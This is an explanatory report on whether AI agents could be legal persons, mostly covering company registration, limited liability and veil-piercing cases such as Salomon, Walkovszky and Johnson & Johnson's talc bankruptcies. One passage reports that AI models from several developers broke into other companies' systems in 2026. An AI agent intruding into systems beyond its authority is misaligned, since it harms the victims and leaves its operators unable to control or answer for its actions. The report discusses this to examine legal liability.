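# Legal personhood for artificial agents: the conditions for granting it and the ways they can be abused

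## What is a legal person?

A legal person is anything that the law treats as having its own rights and duties. Human beings, companies, universities and states are all legal persons. Each can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. AI agents, which are software systems that act towards a goal without routine human supervision, are not legal persons. But they now do much of what people need legal personhood to do, such as booking hotels, negotiating prices and moving money. This raises the question of whom the other side can sue if an agent signs a bad contract or injures somebody.

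Air Canada once argued before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words, according to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*. In 2022 a traveller named Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about the airline's discount for bereaved passengers. According to its reply, he could pay the full fare first and claim the discount within 90 days. This was wrong, and the airline refused his claim. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay. If Air Canada's argument had succeeded, Moffatt would have had a claim against a chatbot that had no money to pay him.

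### Rights, duties, or both

The American jurist Bryant Smith wrote in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1928 that "to be a legal person is to be the subject of rights and duties." He added that either conferring rights or imposing duties confers personality. In 2014 a New York court required both when it refused to extend legal rights to a chimpanzee, on the ground that chimpanzees cannot bear duties. Kurki points out in *Legal Personhood*, a 2023 survey of the subject, that the same reasoning would exclude infants, who cannot bear legal responsibilities either but whom modern law certainly counts as persons.

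Kurki prefers to think of personhood as a bundle that includes protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, access to the courts, the power to make contracts, and responsibility for wrongs. A legal person holds most of these but need not hold all. An infant has the passive part of the bundle. She can own a house, but somebody else must manage it for her, and nobody holds her responsible for what she does. An adult has the active part as well. Kurki concedes that the bundle theory draws a less clear boundary than Smith's one-line test, but it works better for in-between cases.

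Lawyers call a human being a natural person and every other legal person a juristic (or artificial) person. The company is the standard example of a juristic person. William Blackstone defined artificial persons as those "created and devised by human laws for the purposes of society and government" (quoted in *The Corporation Is a Person*).

### What the status involves

The law confers legal personality, and it can do so on things with no human qualities, such as merchant ships. Anderson (2024) argues that maritime law gave ships legal personality, and several other features usually credited to the business corporation, before corporations had them. Admiralty courts still treat the ship as the defendant in some actions. One odd result, which Davies describes in *In Defense of Unpopular Virtues*, is that a ship may be liable for breach of a cargo contract that its owner never made.

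The philosopher John Dewey argued in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926) that "person" in law means what the law makes it mean. There is no more reason to expect a legal person to have a mind than to expect a dry wine to have the properties of a dry solid. Some legal philosophers disagree, holding that the law borrows, or ought to borrow, its idea of a person from morality or metaphysics. Kurki replies that lawmakers would still have to state what follows from a borrowed concept, which seems right. A legislature could therefore make an AI system a legal person today. Moral arguments about such systems may also be relevant to whether it should.

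Legal personality is also divisible, so different persons hold different sets of rights and duties. An American corporation can own land and sue its neighbours, but it cannot invoke the right against self-incrimination at a criminal trial. Lamoreaux and Novak stress that American corporations never had all the rights of natural persons; people formed them to hold property and litigate in a collective name, and the law gave them enough personality to do so. Human beings also hold unequal sets of rights. In Kurki's example from Finland, a child of 12 can veto a change in her religious membership, a child of 15 can make the change with her guardians' consent, and an adult decides alone. Deciding whether to grant an AI system personhood would therefore settle rather little, because lawmakers would also have to decide whether it may hold money or sign contracts, who may sue it, and whether it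 has any claim to something like free speech.

A right or duty on paper may also be unenforceable in practice. The United Nations can be legally responsible for its breaches, yet there is still no reliable procedure for suing it. Similarly, a judgment is worth very little if the defendant is too poor to pay it, or "judgment-proof," as lawyers say.

### How the law confers it

Most juristic persons are created by registration. A general statute sets the conditions, and founders form a new company by filing the required papers. A legislature or a group of states can create one particular person by special statute or treaty, as New Zealand's parliament did for the Whanganui River and six governments did in 1930 for the Bank for International Settlements. A court can also recognise a person that no statute mentions. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for British India, did this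 for a Hindu idol in the 1925 case that *The Personality of an Idol* discusses.

Registration is the route to legal personhood that deserves the most attention for AI. When personhood comes from a special statute or a court case, the legislature or court considers the particular candidate, but under a general statute the legislature has decided in advance for everyone who meets the conditions, and the official at the register mostly checks paperwork.

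### What kind of thing is a company?

Jurists have argued for centuries over why a company should count as a person. The fiction theory holds that only human beings are real persons and that a company is a useful name. Dewey traces this view to the thirteenth-century Pope Innocent IV, who reasoned that a church organisation had no body or will and so could not be excommunicated; its members had to be excommunicated individually. The concession theory holds that a company has only the powers the state grants it. It developed alongside national governments that saw guilds and religious orders as rivals. The German jurist Otto von Gierke championed the real-entity theory, which holds that an organised group has a will of its own and that the law merely recognises a person that already exists. Dewey concluded that these theories settle little, because lawyers had used each for opposite ends.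 Some ascribed real personality to trade unions to make them pay damages, and others did so to strengthen unions against outside control. The fiction theory helped to restrain corporate bodies, but it also gave them an excuse for wrongdoing, because something without a soul could hardly be guilty.

Dewey proposed dropping the question of what a company really is and asking instead which rights and duties fall on whom, and with what effects. He relies on historical episodes that he chose himself, which illustrate the claim more than they prove it. Kurki is less critical of the theories and thinks that some of them answer different questions. For example, one can believe that companies are real groups and still deny them constitutional rights. But this point supports the practical half of Dewey's argument. Likewise, a finding that some AI system really has a will, or really has none, would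 not settle who pays when it injures someone.

### One small company and its debts

Suppose Nora puts $20,000 into a new company, Quayside Deliveries, and owns all of it. Quayside borrows $30,000 from a bank and buys delivery robots. In the company's second month, one of the robots knocks down a pedestrian, Tom, and a court orders Quayside to pay him $400,000.

Separate personality is the rule that a company's rights, property and debts belong to it and not to its owners. Quayside therefore owns the robots and owes the money to the bank and to Tom. Gindis notes in *Legal Personhood and the Firm* that "person" originally meant a mask. Nora now has two masks, her own and the company's, and what she signs in the company's name binds the company. Limited liability is the rule that owners can lose what they put into a company but do not have to pay its debts beyond that. Nora can lose her $20,000,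 but the company's creditors cannot take her house or savings. Separate personality and limited liability together form the liability shield, which protects the people behind a juristic person.

Suppose Quayside sells everything it owns for $50,000. The bank took the robots as security for its loan, so it collects its $30,000 first. Tom gets the other $20,000 and bears $380,000 of the loss himself.

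The bank chose to lend to Quayside, and could read the accounts, charge a higher rate, take security (as it did) or ask Nora to guarantee the loan personally. Tom could do none of this because he is an involuntary creditor, someone who never agreed to take the risk and is owed money because the company harmed him. Quayside was undercapitalised, meaning that it held too little money for the risks of its business. Now that its $50,000 has gone, it is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay what a court orders. Tom has two ways to reach Nora's own money, neither easy. A court may disregard the shield and make her pay, which lawyers call veil piercing, but courts do this only in exceptional cases. Or Tom may show that Nora was negligent herself, for instance in setting the robot's speed, since the shield protects her only as an owner.

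### Agents and principals

A company can act only through others. When Nora signs a garage lease for Quayside, she is the agent, Quayside is the principal, and the lease binds Quayside. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* gives the usual American definition of this relationship, from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law. The principal must show that it wants the agent to act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent must consent.

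An agent's acts bind the principal if the agent had actual authority, meaning that the principal told her to do the thing or let her understand that she could. They also bind the principal if the agent had apparent authority, meaning that something the principal did led an outsider to reasonably believe she had authority. A principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may thereby ratify it.

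The term "AI agent" comes from computing and does not carry this legal meaning. Software that is not a legal person has no capacity to give the consent that the definition requires. Courts can still ask the familiar questions of what the business using the software authorised and what it led its customers to believe. The word "agent" can also mislead in reports of court cases. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California case about software that screens job applicants, the court let discrimination claims go forward on the theory that the vendor company, Workday, rather than its software, was an agent of the employers.

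### Where AI systems stand now

AI systems are not legal persons today, and the law attributes what they do to people or companies. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, explains that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so a claimant has to find a person who is legally responsible for it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body of lawyers, starts from the same premise in its July 2026 legal statement on unintended AI harms. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the statement concludes that contract, negligence and product liability can largely deal with such harms without a special regime for AI.

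Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a paper by two American scholars, Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who separate status (whether something is a legal person) from attribution (who answers for what it did). Courts have long attributed knowledge and intent to companies, which have no minds, so they can attribute the conduct of software to a developer or user without treating the software as a legal person.

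However, it can be hard to decide who is legally responsible for an agent's actions. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. In CNA's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, lawyers said the most obvious defendant was the company that made the agent. But the main US federal statute on computer intrusion requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when a program acts without a human instruction. In October 2026 two US senators announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would expose both the builders and the operators of such agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) compares the bill with one large AI provider's commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

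There may also be harms for which no one is liable. *AI and the Law* imagines a household robot that passes every test and then, for undiscoverable reasons, injures an infant while cleaning. The makers would have a better defence in arguing that they took every reasonable precaution than in arguing that they could not have foreseen the injury. English negligence law requires only that harm of that general kind be foreseeable, and a robot that moves around a home might obviously hurt a child. If the makers did take every reasonable precaution, they were not negligent, and the family loses that claim. The paper does not treat every such outcome as a defect in the law, since people and companies also cause harm for which no one is liable.

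Making the robot a legal person would give the family another party to sue, but that alone would not get them any money, because a new legal person owns nothing until someone gives it property.

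## What must a company do to become a legal person and stay one?

Founders of a company today have to supply a name, an address, one or two signatures and, in some countries, a small sum of money. Forming a company used to be much harder, because founders had to ask for permission and could be refused.

### From charters to registration

For centuries an English business could become a legal person only by royal charter or by its own act of Parliament. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600, and the promoters of canals and railways later applied to Parliament. Each applicant had to argue for its own venture, and the Crown or Parliament could refuse or could limit the company to a particular trade or route.

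General incorporation, or registration under a general statute, made this favour available to anyone who met the statute's requirements. New York passed such a statute for manufacturers in 1811, and the British Parliament introduced registration in 1844. British shareholders remained liable for their company's debts until Parliament gave them limited liability in 1855. For those eleven years, a registered company could hold property and sue in its own name, but its owners lacked the protection that Nora has. A legislature designing a new kind of legal person could also grant it these powers without limiting its owners' liability.

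The Companies Act 1862 let any seven people form a company for a lawful purpose by signing a memorandum and registering it. One person is now enough in the UK, Delaware and Germany. There have long been too many companies for any legislature to debate each one. Delaware alone has about 2 million active business entities, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Compliance update* (2026).

### Forming a company in three places

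Suppose Nora is setting up Quayside again and can choose between a UK private company, a Delaware LLC and a German GmbH. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible US form whose owners, called members, set most of its rules by agreement. GmbH is the German abbreviation for "company with limited liability".

In the UK, she sends the registrar, Companies House, a memorandum stating that she wishes to form a company, and an application that gives its name, registered office, shares and first directors. She can write the company's internal rules, called articles, or accept a standard set. If the papers are in order, the registrar issues a certificate, and Quayside exists from the date on it. The certificate is conclusive evidence that the founders met the requirements for registration, so customers can rely on the company's existence even if there was a mistake in the paperwork.

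Delaware requires less. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, one authorised person signs a certificate of formation, which only has to state the company's name, its registered office and its registered agent (someone in Delaware who accepts legal papers for it). The certificate does not have to name the members or managers. The signer affirms, under penalty of perjury, that the facts are true to the best of their knowledge. The members' agreement stays private and can be oral or implied. The Secretary of State must file any certificate that conforms to law, and the company is a separate legal entity from then on. The Delaware Code also allows a surcharge of up to $10,000 for service within 30 minutes.

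Germany is the most demanding of the three. The Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Limited Liability Companies Act*, an English translation of the GmbH statute, requires a notary for the articles and share capital of at least €25,000. Before applying, founders who contribute cash must pay in a quarter of each share and at least €12,500 in total. The directors assure the local court, which keeps the register, that they can freely use this money, and the court can demand proof if it has serious doubts. The court must refuse the application if the founders have not formed the company properly. The GmbH does not exist until the court registers it, and anyone who acts in its name before then is personally liable. Since August 2022, founders of simple companies have been able to meet the notary by video, according to Niederrheinische IHK's *GmbH* (2026), a chamber of commerce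 guide.

| | UK private company | Delaware LLC | German GmbH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Ends in "Limited" or "Ltd" | Contains "LLC" or the full words | Contains "GmbH" or the full words |
| Registered office | In the part of the UK where it registers | In Delaware, with a registered agent | In Germany |
| Owners | One or more, human or not | One or more, human or not; not named on the certificate | One or more, human or not; named on a public list |
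| Managers | One or more directors, at least one of them human | No human manager required | One or more directors, all human |
| Purpose | Any lawful purpose | Any lawful purpose except banking | Any lawful purpose, which the articles must state |
| Minimum capital | None | None | €25,000, at least half paid in before registration if in cash |
| Fee | £100 online | $70 | Notary and court fees on statutory scales |

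Most of these conditions help outsiders find the company and know what it is. From the label "Ltd", "LLC" or "GmbH", they can see that the owners will probably not pay its debts. They can use the name to identify whom to sue and the registered office to send the claim. Delaware's registered agents may not work solely through a virtual office or a mail-forwarding service, and a claimant who cannot deliver the papers to the agent can serve them on the Secretary of State. So Tom, the injured pedestrian, could always start a lawsuit against Quayside. Capital is the only item in the table that affects whether he would collect anything.

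Even the German minimum would not help him much, because his $400,000 award is sixteen times as large if we treat a euro as a dollar. Quayside would not have to keep the money in reserve and could spend it all on robots in its first week. The minimum is also the same for a florist as for a demolition firm.

Germany has since loosened its minimum capital requirement. Fest (2026) explains in *Einheit 14*, a set of law lectures, that decisions of the European Court of Justice had exposed the GmbH to competition from British companies, which need no minimum capital. In 2008 the German legislature responded with a compromise, the *Unternehmergesellschaft* or UG, which a founder can in theory start with one euro. A UG must show its status in its name. It must also put a quarter of each year's profit, after earlier losses, into reserves, so it builds no reserve if it never makes a profit.

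### The human director

Until the Companies Act 2006, UK law did not restrict companies from serving as directors of other companies. Squire Patton Boggs' *Companies Act 2006* (2010) states that since 1 October 2008 every company has needed at least one director who is a natural person. A company may still sit on another company's board but may not be its sole director, according to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*. In 2015 Parliament voted for a stricter rule. Company Law Club's *Number of Directors* explains that this rule would allow only human beings to be directors, subject to exceptions in regulations. By about 2018 ministers had delayed its start several times, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson.

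A human director gives the authorities somebody to punish. They can imprison her or ban her from running companies, and she cannot escape the ban by registering herself again under a new name. According to Lewis Silkin's *Directors and their general duties*, people under 16 cannot be directors in the UK, and undischarged bankrupts and people disqualified by a court need a court's permission. Germany bars people from being directors for five years after a conviction for certain offences, including failure to file for insolvency.

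A writer on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2017) objects that requiring directors to be human prevents a useful experiment. The writer and Todd Henderson of Chicago had proposed that specialist firms serve on boards or replace them, which they believe would have many advantages over individual directors. They may be right that such firms would manage companies better, but a specialist firm has its own liability shield, and if it failed, a court might again find nobody with money or a career to lose.

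The UK's requirement that a company have at least one human director is weaker than it may look. Suppose a company has one human director and one corporate director, and the human resigns. Teacher Stern's *What happens when you are left with a sole corporate director?* explains that the company is then in breach, and that the government may direct it to appoint a human director. If it does not comply, the company and every officer in default commit an offence, but the company continues to exist. Companies House also does not check whether the human director makes the decisions.

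Delaware's LLC Act allows a company to manage an LLC, because it defines "person" to include companies and trusts. But the LLC must give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a human contact. This contact can be an employee, and her role under the Act is essentially to receive messages. If the LLC doesn't name anyone, its agent may resign, and the LLC then loses its certificate unless it finds a new agent within 30 days.

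### Staying on the register

UK companies file annual accounts and a yearly statement confirming their registered details. The accounts help lenders and suppliers decide whether to give credit, though small companies can publish very little. GmbHs must publish accounts too, but Delaware LLCs do not have to. A Delaware LLC's main regular duty to the state is to pay an annual tax, which Delaware raised from $300 to $400 in 2026.

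A Delaware LLC that misses its tax payment owes a $200 penalty and interest of 1.5% a month. It also loses its good standing and cannot sue in Delaware's courts until it pays. Its contracts remain valid, and outsiders can still sue it. Failing to pay the tax does not by itself make its members liable for its debts. After three years the state cancels the LLC's certificate, but the company can revive it by filing a form and paying what it owes. The law then treats what the company did in the meantime as if the certificate had never lapsed.

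Creditors gain more from the limits on payments to owners. Without them, Nora could empty Quayside's bank account the day after the accident. The Delaware Code's *Limitations on distribution* (2012) forbids a payment to members to the extent that it would leave the company's liabilities greater than the fair value of its assets. UK companies may pay dividends only out of profits. In Germany, shareholders may not take out assets that the company needs to maintain its share capital. If they do, they must generally pay the money back, and if one of them cannot, the others must cover whatever the creditors need.

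These limits mainly protect people to whom the company already owes money. Suppose Quayside had traded profitably for five years before it injured anybody. Nora could lawfully have withdrawn each year's profit, because the company would not yet have owed anything for the accident. Tom would still have had a claim against a company with almost no assets.

A company can end by its owners' choice, by insolvency or by neglect. By default, an LLC under the Delaware Code has perpetual existence, but members holding more than two-thirds of the interests can dissolve it. The Delaware Code's *Distribution of assets* (2014) puts creditors ahead of members when the company is wound up. In Germany, a GmbH's liquidators must wait a year before distributing what is left, and the company exists until the court deletes it from the register. If a GmbH cannot pay its debts, its directors must file for insolvency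 within three weeks at the latest, and culpable delay is a crime. In the UK, the registrar can strike off a company that seems to have stopped doing business, and any property it still has passes to the Crown. A creditor can ask a court to restore the company, normally within six years, but a person with an injury claim can generally ask at any time.

### Why the law offers the status at all

Legislatures accept these weaknesses because companies are useful. A railway cost more than one family could pay, and strangers would hardly have bought shares if they could have lost their houses over the railway's debts. They would also have had to watch one another's finances, since creditors would pursue the richest shareholder first. Limited liability makes that unnecessary, so shares are much easier to trade. Separate personality also lets a business outlast its owners. If Nora dies, Quayside keeps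 its robots and its lease, and her heirs inherit the shares.

Separate personality also reserves the company's assets for its own creditors. Suppose Nora owes $60,000 on her credit cards. The card company may be able to take her shares in Quayside, but it cannot seize the robots. Quayside's bank can therefore lend against the robots without investigating Nora's private debts. Company lawyers call this protection entity shielding. It is the reverse of limited liability, and it benefits Tom as well as the bank.

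Nora could hardly arrange entity shielding by contract, because she would need the agreement of every personal creditor she has or might have in future. She could limit her liability to the bank by negotiating a loan that it may recover only from Quayside's assets, but she could not negotiate with Tom, whom she had never met. Compared with what owners could arrange themselves, statutory limited liability therefore mainly adds protection against people like Tom, which is where the economic case for it is weakest. The need to pool capital does not justify it in Nora's case either, since she is the only investor. The remaining argument is that people will start more businesses if they can cap their losses, which may well be true, but Tom bears part of the cost.

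### Salomon v Salomon

The House of Lords decided the leading case on one-person businesses, *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, in November 1896, and it appeared in the law reports for 1897. Aron Salomon had made boots in Whitechapel for over thirty years and was wealthy. His sons worked for him and kept pressing him for a share of the business. In 1892 he sold it to a new company whose seven shareholders were Salomon, his wife, a daughter and four sons, with one £1 share each.

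The company agreed to pay slightly over £39,000, which Lord Macnaghten called extravagant. Salomon took £20,000 of it in shares, which brought his holding to 20,001 of the 20,007 issued. He took another £10,000 in debentures, documents recording a debt the company owed him, secured on its assets. He received about £1,000 in cash, and the remaining £8,000 or so paid off the old firm's debts. This made him both the company's owner and its principal secured creditor.

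Strikes and a slump in the boot trade followed. Salomon borrowed £5,000 from Edmund Broderip, using the debentures as security, and lent the money to the company. The company missed its interest payments and went into liquidation. After Broderip had been paid, about £1,055 was left. Unsecured creditors were owed £7,733, but Salomon claimed the £1,055 under his debentures, which would have left them nothing. The liquidator, whose job was to gather the company's assets for its creditors, therefore sought the whole £7,733 from Salomon personally.

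The trial judge ruled for the liquidator. He considered the company a mere alias for Salomon and treated it as Salomon's agent, so Salomon, as principal, had to reimburse it. The Court of Appeal reached the same result by calling the company Salomon's trustee. It thought Parliament had meant the Act for seven genuine participants, not for one trader and six relatives included to reach the required number.

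The Lords unanimously reversed the lower courts, which had allowed the company to sue Salomon but had not treated its debts as its own. Lord Halsbury reasoned that if the company was a legal person, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon, and if it was not, Salomon had no agent to reimburse. Lord Watson added that if the scheme was contrary to the Act, there was no valid company, and so no liquidator who could sue on its behalf. The creditors would have had to sue the family as ordinary partners.

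That left the question of whether the company was validly formed. The Act required seven shareholders with at least one share each. It did not require them to be independent of one another or to have a substantial stake, and the judges refused to add such conditions. Lord Macnaghten said, "The company is at law a different person altogether from the subscribers". The judges showed little approval of the result, however. Lord Herschell accepted that Parliament might not have foreseen such a company, and might have set stricter conditions if it had, but he thought the courts' task was to interpret the law, not make it. Lord Macnaghten called it a "great scandal" that debenture holders could generally take everything in a liquidation.

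There is little sign that Salomon meant to cheat anyone. His old business was solvent, he put borrowed money into the new one, and by the time of the appeal he was suing as a pauper. The inflated price the company paid him for the old business is harder to excuse. Lord Macnaghten guessed that Salomon could have sold up and retired with at least £10,000. The debentures alone gave him a claim for that much, so there may have been little behind his £20,000 of supposedly paid-up shares. Under modern German law, a founder who pays for shares with overvalued property must make up the shortfall in cash, and he cannot avoid this by buying the shares with cash that the company returns to him as the price of the property.

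The Lords also argued that the creditors could have protected themselves, since they knew they were dealing with a limited company and could have inspected its registers. Lord Herschell wrote that "no one need trust a limited liability company unless he so please". This is a fair answer to a leather merchant who supplied goods on credit, although a lower-court judge had observed that creditors never look at the register of debentures. The argument fails for Tom, who did not trust Quayside with anything, but the rule in *Salomon* applies to him too unless a court pierces the veil.

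### What the conditions leave unchecked

No registrar in the three systems would ask Nora how fast her robots travel, how much harm they could do, or whether she knows how to run a delivery business. Her answers might matter under other laws, such as those on product safety or compulsory insurance, but a company can exist without satisfying those laws. For most of the history of registration, officials also took founders' word for who they were, though identity checks have recently become stricter.

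Company law has no probationary period. Lord Macnaghten said that "the company attains maturity on its birth". A child acquires legal powers in stages, but a company can borrow money and send robots onto the pavement on the day it is registered. Legislatures could tolerate such light checks partly because companies acted through human beings, who could themselves be sued or prosecuted. A company run by an AI agent could meet most of the same conditions with no human making its decisions.

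## How do owners use companies to escape liability, and when do courts stop them?

Nora did not intend to leave Tom unpaid. An owner who does want to avoid paying people like him can do so in several ways, because a new company costs little to set up and registrars ask few questions.

### Splitting a business into thin companies

In 1962 a taxi ran down John Walkovszky in New York City and severely injured him. Its owner, Seon Cab Corporation, had just two cabs. According to Walkovszky's complaint, William Carlton held shares in ten such corporations, and each cab carried only the $10,000 of liability insurance that state law required. The ten companies shared their finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garage. Walkovszky sued all of them and their shareholders.

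Seon had little else to pay him with. Its only assets were its cabs, which were apparently mortgaged, and its valuable taxi licences, which the city's rules put out of creditors' reach. If one company had owned all twenty cabs, Walkovszky could at least have claimed against the whole fleet.

New York's highest court voted five to two to dismiss the claim against Carlton before trial. Judge Fuld (1966), in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, accepted that people may incorporate specifically to escape personal liability. Courts would pierce the veil to prevent fraud or "to achieve equity", but they used the law of agency as their guide. If the ten companies were really one business, Walkovszky might recover from all ten. To reach Carlton's own money, he had to show that Carlton was using the companies to carry on his personal business, for example by moving his own funds in and out of them as it suited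 him. The complaint did not allege this in enough detail.

Having little capital and only the minimum insurance was not enough by itself to make a company's owner personally liable. Fuld pointed out that thousands of drivers had each incorporated a single cab with the same insurance, and that Walkovszky's theory would make all of them personally liable. If the $10,000 minimum was too low, he wrote, the legislature should raise it.

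Judge Keating, dissenting, thought that Carlton had deliberately undercapitalised the companies and drained their income to avoid paying for the accidents that a fleet on the streets 24 hours a day was bound to have. In his view, the legislature had set the $10,000 insurance minimum so that victims would get something from owners who could afford no more, not to protect owners who could. He would have made shareholders personally liable if they took part in running a company that served the public and had started it with too little capital for liabilities that were certain to arise. Owners who could not afford more cover, or whose companies ran short of money only later, would have kept their limited liability.

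Keating's exceptions largely answer Fuld's worry about the single-cab drivers. But his rule would have judges decide, after an accident, how much capital a taxi company should have had, when the legislature had already set the amount of insurance required. Walkovszky later amended his complaint to allege that Carlton had been doing business personally, and in 1968 the same court allowed the amended complaint to proceed.

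Carlton's arrangement was common, and not the most extreme. In *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (New York Supreme Court, 1958), which Keating cited, one family had divided its taxis among 150 corporations. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared industries across the American economy by how much they exposed workers to hazardous substances. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the motive from the industries in which small companies appeared.

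### Moving old liabilities into a new company

Unlike Carlton, who divided his business before the accident, Johnson & Johnson tried to separate its business from its liabilities after thousands of people had sued. The plaintiffs blamed its talc products, including Johnson's Baby Powder, for ovarian cancer and for mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The company denies that its talc contained asbestos or caused cancer.

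In 2021 Johnson & Johnson's consumer-products subsidiary used a Texas statute that lets a company split in two and choose how to divide its assets and debts between the new companies. One new company took most of the assets and went on selling consumer products. The other, LTL Management, took the talc liabilities and a promise from its sister company and Johnson & Johnson to pay up to about $61.5 billion towards them. LTL had no real business operations and soon filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Lawyers call this manoeuvre the "Texas two-step".

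Chapter 11 halts lawsuits against a debtor while it negotiates a repayment plan with its creditors. In asbestos cases, a plan that wins 75% of the claimants' votes can bind the others, including people who have not yet fallen ill, and send their claims to a trust. Johnson & Johnson hoped such a plan would release it as well as the debtor, so that it could end the litigation without going bankrupt itself.

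The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, stopped the first attempt in January 2023 because LTL was not in financial distress. The judges called the funding promise "an ATM disguised as a contract". Johnson & Johnson had made the promise so large that nobody could accuse it of leaving the claimants with an empty company, but this also made LTL too rich to qualify for bankruptcy.

Hours after its first bankruptcy case was dismissed, LTL accepted a smaller promise worth about $30 billion and filed for bankruptcy again. Judge Ambro (2024), in *In re LTL Management LLC*, recounts that LTL's chief legal officer admitted the change was meant to answer the court's point about financial distress. The attempt failed because LTL's own worst-case estimate of its talc liabilities was $21 billion, and the parent company behind the new promise would have fetched an estimated $22.3 billion even in a forced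 sale. Ambro's court upheld the second dismissal but left to a separate lawsuit the question of whether LTL had acted in bad faith by giving up more than $30 billion that Johnson & Johnson had promised it.

Johnson & Johnson then turned to a Texas bankruptcy court with a new subsidiary, Red River Talc, and a plan to pay about $9 billion to women with ovarian and other gynaecological cancers. Over 90,000 claims were at stake, and Red River reported that 83% of the votes favoured the plan. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected it in *In re Red River Talc LLC* (2025) because claimants' law firms had voted tens of thousands of claims without hearing from their clients or without authority to vote for them. The plan would also have released retailers and a former Johnson & Johnson company from claims, with no way for claimants to opt out. The judge remarked that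 "there is no real company or jobs to save here" and dismissed the whole case on 31 March 2025.

The company went back to fighting the claims one by one. Johnson & Johnson (2025) announced that it would reverse about $7 billion it had set aside for the bankruptcy plan, and said it had won 16 of the 17 ovarian cases tried in the previous 11 years. Juries then awarded $966 million against it in Los Angeles and $1.5 billion in Baltimore in late 2025, according to *Jury* (2026), an article on a website for asbestos claimants. In July 2026, the federal court handling the combined ovarian cases ordered the claimants to show why it should not dismiss their claims, because they seemed unable to prove that talc had caused any particular woman's cancer. Five days later, Johnson & Johnson (2026) announced a $5.5 billion settlement of the remaining 76,000 or so ovarian claims, on condition that at least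 95% of them are included. The condition had still not been met in October, according to Exame's *O que é o 'acordo do talco'* (2026).

The settlement averages about $72,000 per claim, and the rejected plan about $100,000. The comparison is rough, because the $9 billion also had to cover future patients and the claimants' evidence had become weaker by 2026. The claimants as a group probably didn't gain money from the court's refusal, but they kept the right to choose for themselves whether to settle.

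No court had to pierce Johnson & Johnson's corporate veil, because the company kept promising to pay. The courts used bankruptcy law to stop its plan, but this took about three and a half years, and most talc trials were on hold during that time. If a parent promised its new company much less from the start, the new company might pass the financial-distress test. Claimants could then challenge the split between the companies as an unlawful attempt to put assets beyond their reach, but they would have to win that case before they could collect from those assets.

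### Hiding the owner

Walkovszky knew that Carlton was an owner, but a rule that makes owners pay does not help a claimant who cannot find out who owns a company. Owners who want to hide often use shell companies, which have little or no business of their own. International standards require firms that set up companies for clients to check who those clients are, usually by asking for certified copies of identity documents.

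In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms comply by posing as customers who wanted an anonymous company. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries. Some of the customers looked harmless, while others resembled corrupt officials, money launderers or people financing terrorism. In some emails, the customer mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them. In others, the customer offered to pay extra if the provider would skip the paperwork.

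Of the providers that replied, 52% asked for proper identification, 26% asked for something weaker, and 22% asked for no identity documents. Providers in tax havens did better than those in rich countries, a result that AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) also reports. Mentioning the rules made no difference, even with penalties attached, but offering extra money made providers much less likely to ask for certified documents. Fewer providers replied to the customers who might be financing terrorism, but *Global Shell Games* found that those who did reply were less likely than usual to ask for documents or refuse service.

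As Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014) explains, the researchers assigned the emails at random, so they could be confident that differences in the replies came from differences in the emails. The overall figure of 52% is less certain, because a provider that asked for nothing in its first reply might have asked later, and the researchers did not go on to buy the companies. The emails also date from 2011 and 2012, so the figures predate the ownership registers that governments later introduced.

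Britain has tightened the rules for its company register. Since 2016 most UK companies have had to declare their "people with significant control", broadly anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes. For years Companies House published these names without checking them. On 18 November 2025 it began to require new directors to verify their identity, typically by matching their face to a passport or driving licence, and it gave existing directors and controllers about a year to do the same. A director who acts without verifying her identity commits an offence. These checks should stop people from registering companies under invented names, but they cannot show whether a verified person is the real owner or is lending her name to somebody else.

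The United States, by contrast, has stopped requiring its own companies to report who owns them. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report the people who own or control them to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime agency. The register was never public, but investigators could use it. According to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026), the original rule covered about 32 million companies. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the US, which left about 20,000 foreign ones. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The agency will also delete what Americans had already reported, according to *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026).

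On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemptions and stop the deletion. They argue that Congress did not authorise the Treasury to exempt more than 99.9% of the companies the Act covered, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026). They also argue that the remaining foreign companies can easily avoid reporting. Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026) notes that a foreign company need only set up an American subsidiary to do so. A federal appeals court upheld the Act itself in December 2025, and a petition to the Supreme Court followed. A future administration could bring reporting back, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026).

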